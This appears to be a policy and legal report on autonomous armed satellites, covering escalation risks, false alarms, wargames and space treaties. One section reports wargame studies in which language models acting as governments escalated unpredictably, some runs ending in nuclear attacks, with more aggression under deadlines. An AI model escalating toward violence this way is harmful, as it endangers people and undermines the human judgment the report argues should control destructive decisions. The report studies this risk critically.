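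Estimates of the damage from a nuclear explosion in orbit today vary. Huber writes that one detonation would immediately reach about 20% of the low-orbit region and that trapped electrons could go on damaging satellites for months to years. If satellites were spread evenly through that region, the first burst would reach about 3,000 active ones. Danagoulian expects one weapon to destroy most satellites in low orbit. The estimates differ mainly because the effects of trapped electrons are hard to predict, as Starfish Prime showed. The damage also depends heavily on the explosion's size and altitude and on how well each satellite resists radiation. Huber notes that US damage calculations have historically included only the effects that planners could model with confidence, so they may well be too low.

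Large constellations may make a nuclear weapon more attractive to an attacker. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that the Soviet Union built anti-satellite missiles to destroy a small number of valuable American satellites. Those missiles can do little against thousands of cheap satellites, but one nuclear explosion could disable many at once. US officials suspect that a Russian satellite, Kosmos 2553, is testing parts for such a weapon. Russia says the satellite is for surveillance and remote sensing.

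Damaged satellites do not recover when the radiation fades. Thousands might be unable to manoeuvre, and operators could not restore control as they could after a software fault. The hypothetical scenario behind the CRASH Clock would then be real for a large part of low orbit until drag brought the dead satellites down. The attacker's own satellites would face the same radiation and debris.

### What this means for handing decisions to machines

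A machine that jams the wrong satellite does damage only while the jamming continues. If a person switches off the transmitter after two minutes, the satellite loses two minutes of service. Even a late correction limits the harm, so supervision by a human on the loop works reasonably well for jamming.

The same supervision gives much less protection against mistakes when the weapon destroys its target. An interceptor that can accelerate sideways at twice the Earth's gravity has to begin turning a little over two seconds before impact to miss a satellite by 50 m. Even with a working data link, the order would have to come several seconds earlier to allow for the operator's reaction time and the signal delay. After that, the operator can no longer prevent the collision. The collision cannot be undone, and at an altitude of 1,000 km the fragments could endanger other countries' satellites for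 centuries.

Better target recognition would make such mistakes rarer but would not reduce the damage each one does. Even if a weapon picked the wrong target only once in a thousand shots, its correct shots would also leave debris at that altitude. The case for a human decision before each destructive attack is therefore strongest where fragments last longest and where a satellite's owners have hours to respond, as they usually do.

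According to the Federation of American Scientists, armed forces already prefer reversible methods in practice, and no state has ever used a ground-launched missile against another state's satellite. A destructive weapon can also be tested without creating debris, because a satellite can fire a projectile without hitting anything (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*).

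Reversible attacks such as jamming still need limits when software carries them out. Ending the jamming restores the signal but does not undo an accident that happened while a ship or aircraft was without navigation. Jamming that cuts a constellation off from tracking data becomes more dangerous with every hour, because the satellites are avoiding collisions using increasingly outdated predictions. One safeguard would be for every automatic jamming order to expire after a few minutes unless a person renews it. The jammer would then switch itself off if its operators lost contact with it. No equivalent safeguard can work after a destructive weapon hits, so a person has to decide before it fires or, at the latest, while it can still turn away.

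## Could automated constellations start or widen a war?

No known satellite manoeuvre, whether automated or ordered by a person, has led to an armed attack. Automation could still contribute to a war that neither side wanted, in at least four ways. People may mistake a satellite's harmless approach for an attack, or two automated systems may react to each other faster than their operators can intervene. Software may act on false data before anyone checks it. An attack on a satellite with ordinary military uses may also damage the systems that warn of a nuclear strike.

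| Route to conflict | What has to happen | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Misread approach | The owner of the approached satellite assumes the worst and uses force before learning the purpose | Starlink satellites near China's space station in 2021, which led to a protest |
| Two systems reacting to each other | Each response looks like a new threat and provokes a stronger one | None in orbit; the US stock market crash of May 2010 |
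| False or planted data | A weapon fires before anyone finds the error | None in orbit; a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003 |
| Damage to satellites with a nuclear role | The victim thinks a nuclear strike is coming and acts on that belief | None |

### Harmless approaches that look hostile

On 2 September 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid a SpaceX Starlink satellite. Both operators treated the encounter as a traffic problem. They had exchanged emails when the collision risk was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX had decided not to act. The estimate later rose above 1 in 1,000, but SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages.

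Similar encounters led to a diplomatic dispute two years later. China's space station dodged Starlink satellites on 1 July and 21 October 2021, with crew on board both times, according to the South China Morning Post's *SpaceX Starlink satellites twice came too close, China tells UN chief*. China told the United Nations that the October satellite had been manoeuvring continuously and that China could not predict its next move. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of ignoring its treaty obligations, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams US after space station's close encounters with Elon Musk's satellites* (2021). An expert quoted in *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China's sensibility*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, suspected a deliberate test of China's reactions. The United States replied that it had found no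 significant risk of collision.

SpaceX was probably just running its network, but China could not tell what rules SpaceX's satellites were following. Although astronauts were at risk, China only moved its space station and waited until December to complain. A government already expecting an attack might be less patient. In a threat assessment republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), the think tank CSIS warns of such misunderstandings because satellites that repair other satellites or remove debris behave much like weapons.

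Some close approaches between satellites are clearly practice. In 2024 five Chinese satellites, three Shiyan-24Cs and two Shijian-6s, manoeuvred around one another in low orbit. General Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-in-command, called this "dogfighting in space", Defense One reported. In November 2026 two more Chinese satellites flew in close formation for an extended period, in an orbit full of Starlink satellites. Integrity Flash's *China Practices Sustained Rendezvous Operations in a Starlink-Dominated Orbit* (2026) notes that this skill is necessary for inspecting, shadowing, attacking or servicing another satellite. Because all these satellites were Chinese, the manoeuvres are evidence of China's abilities but not of its intentions.

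### The approach to ICEYE-X36

In October 2026 a Russian military satellite, Kosmos 2612, closed in on ICEYE-X36, a 90 kg radar satellite. ICEYE-X36 belongs to the Finnish company ICEYE, is registered in the United States and is part of a constellation that supplies images to Ukraine's military.

Suspicion had begun in May, when Kosmos 2612 and several satellites launched with it tilted their orbits by 0.8 degrees to match ICEYE-X36's. One of the Russian satellites passed within about 13 km of it. Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite* reports that three respected independent observers, including Jonathan McDowell, thought this was probably a coincidence. Many satellites use that altitude, ICEYE has dozens of satellites, and inspecting one would not take five spacecraft. But there were also signs of intent. According to Greg Gillinger, an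 analyst at Integrity ISR, ICEYE-X36 was the nearest satellite to the Russian group in the same orbital plane. Meduza adds that the Russian satellites had used their own fuel to get there, which shortens their working lives.

Kosmos 2612's October manoeuvres make it very unlikely that it approached ICEYE-X36 by coincidence. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) reports that Kosmos 2612 climbed on 29 September, came most of the way back down on 11 October and made fine adjustments from 13 to 15 October. Because higher orbits take longer, the temporary climb changed its position relative to ICEYE-X36. Novelly's *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent* (2026) reports that the distance fell from more than 320 km to about 5 km in a day. According to Novelly's *New image shows Russian approach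 of U.S. satellite* (2026), LeoLabs put the closest approach at roughly 500 m and said Kosmos 2612 began drifting away on 18 October. A Russian launch analyst quoted in Meduza's *Russian military satellite comes dangerously close to a radar satellite* (2026) gave a distance of 26 m on 19 October, which is hard to reconcile with LeoLabs' account.

Experts with good public data therefore needed five months to become confident that the approach was deliberate, and they still don't know its purpose. A US official called the approach "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations", while Russia dismissed the accusation as "unfounded" (Wilkins, 2026, *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"*). An analyst quoted in Eckel's *Star Wars* saw potential hostile intent but thought Russia was more likely sending a signal. The launch analyst suggested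 that Russia wanted ICEYE to waste fuel on dodging. That works only if the pursuer has more fuel to spare, because it has to match nearly every change of speed.

Kosmos 2612 did not break any agreed limit on how close satellites may come to each other. A space lawyer told Novelly that states generally keep their satellites about 10 km apart, but no strict legal limit exists. Space Scout's claim that no satellite had ever made such an approach without consent is too broad, because Russian and US satellites had already approached foreign ones in geostationary orbit. Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles* cites an astronomer suggesting, more narrowly, that this may be the first unapproved rendezvous in low orbit.

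### Commercial satellites as targets

Russia warned in 2022 that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. The law of armed conflict lets a state attack an object if its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Space Scout's argument that Russia cannot lawfully attack ICEYE's satellites because ICEYE is neutral is therefore too simple. Whether ICEYE-X36 meets the legal test is unclear, because ICEYE has not disclosed which of its satellites serve Ukraine.

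Even a lawful attack on a satellite could widen the war. ICEYE-X36, for example, belongs to a Finnish company and is registered in the US, and both countries are in NATO. But governments can choose restraint. NATO did not respond with force when Russia hacked the commercial satellite network KA-SAT on the day of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though the hack disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe and cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines. The satellite survived that attack, though, and a physical strike on one would be a clearer act of war.

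Companies' decisions can also affect a crisis. In *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, Ayala Arboleda (2026) warns that private operators may be caught in an escalating conflict. If a company's satellites automatically surrounded or followed an intruder, the other side might assume a government had ordered the maneuver when an engineer had programmed it in advance.

### When two automated systems react to each other

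A spiral between two automated systems requires each side's software to detect the other's moves, treat them as threats and respond in a way that looks threatening in turn. The responses also have to grow. Suppose each one is *k* times as strong as the move that provoked it. After *n* responses, the strength is

$$S_n=S_0\,k^n$$

where *S*<sub>0</sub> is the strength of the original move. If *k* is 0.8, ten responses reduce it to about a tenth. If *k* is 1.5, they multiply it by 58. At one response every ten seconds, this would take less than two minutes. Whether the exchange dies out depends on the rules that people wrote. Automation mainly reduces the time they have to notice a bad rule and change it.

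No such spiral has happened in orbit. The nearest case is from January 2022, when the US inspection satellite USA 270 approached two Chinese satellites in geostationary orbit. The Chinese satellites moved off in opposite directions, and one moved to where it had a sunlit view of USA 270. These maneuvers were slow enough for people to direct.

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall, but rival satellite fleets have no shared system that could pause them both.

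Ordinary collision avoidance is less likely to escalate, since a successful dodge removes the reason for another. Two satellites can still dodge into each other's path. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, points out that SpaceX's plan for preventing this depends on cooperation from rivals. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025), in *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, warn that self-learning systems might behave unexpectedly and escalate a conflict unintentionally. This is plausible, but most satellites still follow fixed rules, so the greater danger at present is that those rules interact badly.

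### False data and the one-in-a-million alarm

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected from clouds triggered its sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

A person does not always catch the mistake. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. An operator who sees only the software's conclusion has much less basis for doubting it than Petrov, who had a reason independent of his computer.

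An invented example shows how often a satellite's software might make such a mistake. Suppose a constellation has 1,000 close passes a day and its software mistakes one pass in a million for an attack:

$$1{,}000\ \text{passes per day}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.001\ \text{false alarms per day}$$

That is one false alarm every 1,000 days on average, with about a 31% chance of at least one in any year. The error rate is a guess, but the number of passes is realistic. Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, or about 970 a day, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

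If the constellation responds to a false alarm every 1,000 days by dodging, nobody notices the extra dodge among the million others. If it responds with force, it attacks an innocent satellite every 2.7 years. With one real attack every ten years, nearly four out of five shots would be mistakes, even if the software detected every real attack.

If a person had to approve each attack and caught 99 of every 100 false alarms, mistaken attacks would fall to about one every 270 years. The improvement would be much smaller if the person relied on the same faulty data as the software.

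To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below one in a million, engineers would have to observe about three million harmless passes without a false alarm, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 passes a day. They could save time by replaying old recordings, but those would come mostly from peacetime.

A crisis could raise both the number of close passes and the error rate. If satellites manoeuvred more and jamming degraded the tracking data, there might be 5,000 close passes a day and one error per 100,000 passes, which would cause a false alarm every 20 days on average. Planted data is worse, because an attacker who learns what triggers the software can cause an alarm on purpose. A third country could use this to try to provoke two others into fighting.

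### Satellites that also serve nuclear forces

Many satellites support both nuclear and conventional forces, which Ayala Arboleda calls entanglement. A missile-warning satellite, for example, can detect a nuclear attack and help shoot down conventional missiles. An enemy might attack the satellite only to win a conventional battle, but its owner might fear that the enemy was disabling its warning system before a nuclear strike.

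Official doctrines make this danger more than theoretical. In 2018 the United States listed attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's 2020 doctrine also allowed a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Neither policy requires a nuclear response, and no state has destroyed another's warning satellite, so nobody knows how a government would react.

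For now, the risk is mostly in higher orbits. Ayala Arboleda writes that no satellite in low orbit is believed to provide missile warning or transmit nuclear launch orders, though commercial constellations there may do so in future. The US plan to move missile warning to lower orbits would put warning satellites closer to those that guide conventional weapons. Hundreds of warning satellites would be much harder to blind than a few, so losing one would be less alarming. But if relay and warning satellites shared a network, a cyberattack meant to stop targeting data might also interrupt nuclear warning.

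Automation adds to the danger when software chooses targets by their military value without data on which ones have a nuclear role. The attacker's planners might not have that data, since governments keep some of these roles secret.

### Evidence from wargames and language models

Wargames about space itself have produced little public evidence. The US armed forces have held the Schriever space wargames since 2001, but the detailed results are classified.

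*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND Corporation wargame on a related question, set in a future Asian crisis in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. Players signaled resolve by changing how much their machines could do alone, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. Because this was a single game, it shows that such escalation is conceivable but not how often it would happen.

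*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players. The game varied whether a team could hack its opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own system might be vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, but vulnerability led some to delegate or automate decisions about nuclear use. Players' confidence in their own ability to hack encouraged more aggressive attacks on the opponent's forces. The game concerned cyberattacks, but an attack on warning satellites could create similar incentives.

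Other researchers have let language models play the governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional US-Chinese crisis. The models and experts made similar choices overall but differed considerably on individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

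In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. One model was restrained in games with no fixed end but far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

These studies show almost nothing about the software that controls satellites. A collision-avoidance program calculates probabilities and fires a thruster. It does not choose among political options or reason in words about credibility or resolve. The models were also playing a game with invented consequences, and the scenarios and available actions affected their choices. The results are more relevant to a commander who asks a language model how to respond to Kosmos 2612. Payne's deadline result is a reason to test a model under time pressure before trusting its advice in that situation.

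### Do large numbers deter an attack?

The best argument that constellations make war less likely is that they make small attacks pointless. Destroying one of 400 satellites removes 0.25% of the constellation, yet the attacker still risks retaliation. After the October approach, ICEYE similarly told Novelly that it had designed its constellation for "continuity and resilience". A state that can lose a few satellites without losing the service also has less reason to shoot first or to retaliate before it knows what happened.

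Automation can strengthen this effect. A satellite that dodges by itself gives diplomats and commanders more time, and programmers can leave out any instruction to fire. Starlink satellites have made an enormous number of automatic manoeuvres, which have led to very few diplomatic disputes and no known military response.

Russia's behaviour towards Starlink fits this argument. Russia has strong reasons to stop the service in Ukraine and has jammed it, but it has not physically attacked the satellites. Fear of American retaliation could explain this equally well, so the case cannot prove that having many satellites deters attacks.

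A rule never to fire also reassures only those who believe it. An opponent cannot see the rule from outside, and the owner could change it with a software update during a crisis. The players in the RAND game changed their machines' settings for this kind of reason.

Large numbers of satellites may push an attacker towards weapons that affect a whole orbit, such as cyberattacks on shared software or nuclear explosions. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that intelligence services of two NATO countries suspected Russia of developing another such weapon, which would release hundreds of thousands of small pellets into Starlink's orbits. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation doubted that Russia was pursuing it.

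A rough calculation supports some of that doubt. Suppose 500,000 pellets spread evenly through a layer 20 km thick at an altitude of 550 km, which also contains 5,000 satellites, each with 10 square metres of vulnerable area. At an average closing speed of 10 km/s, the pellets would hit about two satellites a day. Air drag would pull steel pellets 3 mm across out of the layer within about three months, so they would hit at most about 160 satellites, or 3% of the total. A denser cloud aimed at part of the orbit could do more damage there. As they fell, the pellets would also cross the orbits of the International Space Station and China's space station.

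Large constellations therefore probably make a small attack less likely, but they also make a state determined to stop the service more likely to choose a very destructive one. The temptation is greatest for a state with few satellites of its own in low orbit. China would lose more from such an attack as Guowang grows, while Russia, which has no large constellation yet, would lose much less.

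## What do the existing space treaties forbid?

A state may legally orbit an armed satellite that chooses its own targets, as long as the satellite carries no nuclear weapon or other weapon of mass destruction. Treaties limit what the satellite may do in orbit and can make its owner pay for damage, but none of the space treaties mentions software or requires a person to approve an attack.

| Rule | Forbids or requires | Permits | Leaves unclear for an autonomous armed satellite |
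|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article III | Forbids force that breaks the UN Charter | Self-defence | Whether an honest mistake by software excuses an attack |
| Article IV | Forbids nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in orbit | Conventional weapons in orbit | Which new weapons cause "mass destruction" |
| Article VI | Requires states to authorise and supervise companies | Private satellites that serve armed forces | How closely a state must supervise a company's software |
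| Article IX | Requires due regard for other states, and consultation before harmful interference | Close approaches, with no minimum distance | When to consult about a manoeuvre that software picks in seconds |
| Liability Convention | Requires payment for damage in orbit if a state was at fault | Refusing to pay if nobody can prove fault | What "fault" means when no person chose the act |
| Registration Convention | Requires states to register satellites | Vague descriptions of their purpose | Whether a satellite's "general function" includes being armed |
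| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Forbids nuclear explosions in space | Tests of other weapons | Whether it applies in wartime |
| Radio rules of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Forbid harmful interference | Most military radio use | How far the military exemption covers jamming |

### Which weapons may a state put in orbit?

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) bans states from putting nuclear weapons or "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit. It also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not in orbit, so lasers, guns, jammers and interceptors are legal there. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador who explained the treaty to the Senate in 1967, also described the orbital ban as applying to weapons of mass destruction.

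The Soviet Union used this freedom in 1974, when it launched Almaz OPS-2, a military space station with a 23 mm automatic cannon. The station's test firing was probably the only time anyone has fired a gun in space, according to *Humanity on the final frontier* (Kuplic and Sawmiller, 2024), a study by two US Space Command lawyers giving their personal views.

The Outer Space Treaty is hard to read as a ban on all weapons in space, because it reserves only celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and a general ban would make Article IV's narrower one pointless. Some analysts still think the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes amount to a general ban, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* reports. Simonen and colleagues cite a more careful argument, which derives a duty of peaceful use from Article III.

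The weapons that the United States disclosed in September 2026 are therefore legal to keep in orbit unless they are nuclear, chemical or biological. Officials described them as defensive, though *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (West, 2026) notes that US doctrine uses "space control" for both offensive and defensive operations. The distinction doesn't matter under Article IV, which bans weapons from orbit based only on their type.

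The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. A UN commission's 1948 definition included future weapons as destructive as an atomic bomb, which leaves room for argument about new designs. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) discusses whether the pellet weapon that Russia may be developing against Starlink would qualify. By the rough estimate given earlier, the weapon would hit only about 3% of the satellites in its path. Because it would also kill nobody on the ground, it is hard to argue that it is as destructive as an atomic bomb.

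Article IV also covers only weapons placed in orbit. A nuclear missile may pass through space on its way to a target, and a satellite that tests parts for a nuclear weapon without carrying one does not break the rule. US officials suspect Kosmos 2553 of doing such tests. The treaty provides no way to check what a satellite carries.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space, so a party to it could not legally repeat the Starfish Prime test. China never joined, and the US government told the Senate in 1963 that the treaty would not prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war.

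### When may a satellite use force?

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty makes international law, including the UN Charter, apply in space. The Charter forbids states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an "armed attack". The Charter does not define that term, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify. The United States claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. Kuplic and Sawmiller think destroying another state's military communications satellite would probably qualify as an armed attack. As of 2024, no state had publicly accused another of using force in space, so no court had ruled on the question.

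The most detailed guide to these disputes is the Woomera Manual, a set of 48 rules with commentary by an international group of experts. It is not binding, but 24 states commented on a draft in 2022. The manual concludes that jamming a satellite is unlikely to count as a use of force, because in more than 60 years no state has claimed that it does. The Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024), by an editor of the manual and a colleague, adds that states make an exception for early-warning satellites.

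A close approach alone therefore does not justify firing by software that guards a satellite. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but approaching a satellite is legal at any distance and usually harmless. If the software fired at a spacecraft just for coming within 5 km, its owner would probably be in breach of the UN Charter.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to act with "due regard" for the interests of other states, and to consult them before any planned activity that it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference. Kuplic and Sawmiller think that repeatedly jamming a satellite or damaging one with a laser would probably violate the duty of due regard. They also write that no state has ever held or demanded consultations under Article IX. When software picks a manoeuvre within seconds, there is no time to consult anyone, but a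 state plans the system months or years ahead and could consult others then about when it will dodge, follow or shoot.

A state defending itself may suspend treaty duties that would prevent its defense, but an aggressor may not. If software on each side classifies the other side's move as an attack, both governments may believe they are entitled to suspend those duties.

### Private operators, registration and radio

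Under Article VI, states are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. It can be hard to tell which state is responsible for a particular satellite. The Space Review notes that a satellite's legal ties to several countries can be far more complicated than a ship's ties to the country whose flag it flies. ICEYE-X36, for example, has a Finnish owner but is registered in the US.

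The Woomera Manual limits this responsibility. If a company's satellites surrounded an intruder on their own initiative, the state would have to answer for any breach of space law. But the manual concludes that Article VI does not turn a company's act into a use of force or an armed attack by its government. Space lawyers have traditionally read the article without such limits, and states discussed the point at length during the consultation. An opponent might not accept the manual's interpretation in a crisis.

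The Registration Convention of 1975 requires states to tell the United Nations who launched an object, when and where it was launched, and its basic orbit and "general function". A description as vague as the one Chinese state media gave of Shiyan-33 would satisfy the convention. A state does not have to report a software update that lets a satellite attack without approval.

The ITU, a UN agency, records which satellites may use which frequencies, and its rules forbid harmful interference with their signals. Article 48 of its constitution largely exempts military radio, which must prevent harmful interference only "so far as possible". The rules cover only radio waves, so dazzling a satellite's camera with a laser does not break them.

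### Two protections that have lapsed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences in space. In the 1980s the Reagan administration argued that the treaty allowed both countries to develop and test systems based on new technologies such as lasers, but the United States later returned to the stricter reading. It left the treaty in June 2002.

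If the ABM Treaty were still in force, the United States could not even test Golden Dome's interceptors in orbit. But the treaty never bound China, so it would not have prohibited the October 2026 test. It also contained no general ban on anti-satellite weapons.

New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, protected some satellites directly. According to NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, the satellites, radars and other sensors that a state uses to check compliance. This ban would have covered blinding a satellite that was counting missile silos, but not jamming one that relayed orders to troops.

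The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep observing its central limits informally and that the United States did not respond. Those limits concern numbers of weapons, so accepting the offer might not have preserved the promise about satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that the promise had also reassured each side that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems.

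No equivalent has replaced the promise. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but no negotiations had begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of formal nuclear arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026).

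Two Cold War agreements offer partial substitutes. One from 1971 obliges Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Notification could help clear up a misunderstanding, but the agreement does not forbid the interference. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 forbids interference only with the means of checking the size of underground nuclear tests. Neither agreement includes China.

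### How the law of armed conflict applies

In a war between states, the law of armed conflict applies alongside space law. Its main rules on targets are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Russia and China have joined but the United States has not. The United States accepts many of these rules as customary law, including the two most relevant here, distinction and proportionality. According to the Lieber Institute, most states agree that the general rules on targets also apply in orbit.

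Many of these rules cover only an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts any operation that disables an object as an attack, while other lawyers require physical damage. Kuplic and Sawmiller describe a cyber operation that turns a communications satellite's antennas towards the Sun and overwrites its software so that the owner cannot turn them back. The satellite is undamaged but permanently useless. Anyone who programs a system to carry out such operations has to decide which definition it will follow.

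Distinction means attacking only military objectives. Whether a satellite counts as one depends on how the enemy uses it. Express AM7, for example, is a communications satellite that Airbus built for a Russian state company. A German firm sells capacity on it to private and government customers in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. A camera on an approaching weapon could identify the satellite, but its images would not show who is using it that day.

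Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". Software can estimate how many fragments a strike would create, but it would have much more difficulty estimating the military advantage, which depends on what else is happening in the war. The law also gives no number for "excessive". Commanders could set a fixed rule in advance, such as no destructive shots above 600 km, but they would have to revise it as the war changed.

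The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to choose methods that spare civilians where possible. The Woomera Manual treats this choice as critical in orbit because of debris, so a force that could achieve the same result by jamming a satellite should normally not shatter it. The protocol places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". For an autonomous weapon, those are the people who switch it on. They must also cancel an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military, but if the weapon has lost contact, only its software can do so.

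Article 36 of the protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. States need not publish the results, and the article does not specify when a software update makes an approved weapon "new". A controller that engineers retrain every month could soon behave differently from the version lawyers reviewed.

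The 1977 convention on hostile environmental modification may also apply. Simonen and colleagues consider it the existing treaty most likely to restrict how states use force in space. It forbids hostile manipulation of natural processes that has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Deliberately filling the Earth's radiation belts with electrons might violate it, but creating a debris cloud probably would not, because the cloud is not a natural process.

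### Who pays when software rams a satellite?

Suppose country A has an automated guard satellite at an altitude of 1,000 km, country B has an inspection satellite and country C has a weather satellite. In peacetime, B's satellite changes course without notice and is due to pass 200 m from a satellite that the guard protects. The guard's software misclassifies the approach as an attack, and the guard rams B's satellite at 10 km/s without approval from anyone in A. Two days later, a fragment from the collision destroys C's satellite.

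A is responsible for the guard's actions. The software has no legal standing, and states answer for their armed forces even when those forces exceed their orders. A might plead self-defence, but B was not attacking. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity in self-defence "strict and objective", which leaves little room for a defence of honest mistake.

Under the Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (1972), or Liability Convention, a state must always pay for damage that its satellite does on the ground, but it pays for damage in orbit only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. B has to prove that A was a launching state of the guard, meaning that A launched it, arranged the launch or provided the launch site. B also has to prove that the guard caused the damage and that A was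 at fault. Radar tracks could show the guard turning towards B's satellite, but fault is harder to prove, partly because the convention does not define it.

If fault means breaking a legal duty, B should win because A used force without a valid reason, regardless of how carefully A had tested the software. If fault means carelessness, B has to find an earlier careless decision by a person, who may have written the rules, chosen the tests or allowed the guard to ram without approval. B can criticise the rules if the software followed them, or the testing if it did not.

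A could reply that it had tested the software thoroughly and that such a rare error was unforeseeable. The false-alarm example given earlier shows the weakness of this defence. One mistaken attack every 1,000 days comes to about 1.8 in five years, which makes at least one very likely:

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-e^{-1.8}\approx 84\%$$

A's engineers could have calculated that a mistake was likely, though they could not have predicted this particular one. Letting the system ram satellites despite that risk would be careless, even if it had passed every test.

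B also needs evidence, but A holds the guard's logs, training data and test results, and the convention gives B no right to see them. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice let a victim state rely more freely on indirect evidence when the other state had exclusive control of the territory where the damage occurred. A tribunal might extend that reasoning to data that only A controls.

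C has an easier legal case because it needs to prove only that either A or B was at fault, and can then claim the full amount from either. If C's satellite was worth $100 million, B might have to pay all of it despite having lost its own satellite. If a tribunal then assigned 80% of the fault to A and 20% to B for the unannounced course change, B could recover $80 million from A. If nobody could establish the shares, A and B would each bear half. A would save $30 million if its secrecy about the software prevented the tribunal from working out who was more at fault.

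C must also show that the fragment came from this collision. This is feasible if the fragment hit C's satellite two days after the collision and radars had tracked it. But if the two satellites that collided weighed 1,000 kg each, NASA's breakup formula gives about 79,000 fragments larger than 1 cm, most of them too small to track, on top of the debris already in orbit. If one of these fragments hit C's satellite ten years later, C could hardly prove that it came from this collision.

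C might try to avoid the fault requirement by relying on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that Article VII makes launching states liable without mentioning fault. But states wrote the Liability Convention to develop that article, so a tribunal would probably apply the convention's more specific rule.

No tribunal has decided what fault means in orbit. The only well-known claim under the Liability Convention followed the crash of Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, in Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, but Canada did not have to prove fault because the damage was on the ground. If diplomacy fails, either side can demand a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

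A negotiated payment is therefore the most likely outcome. In 1988, for example, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal responsibility.

### Which gaps come from autonomy?

Most of the legal problems would remain if an officer on the ground, rather than software, misread the approach and ordered the ramming. Conventional weapons in orbit would still be legal, and satellites could still approach one another at any distance. "Fault" would still have no definition, C still could not trace a small fragment, and neither B nor C could force A to accept a binding judgment. These gaps date from the 1960s and 1970s, when states wrote the treaties.

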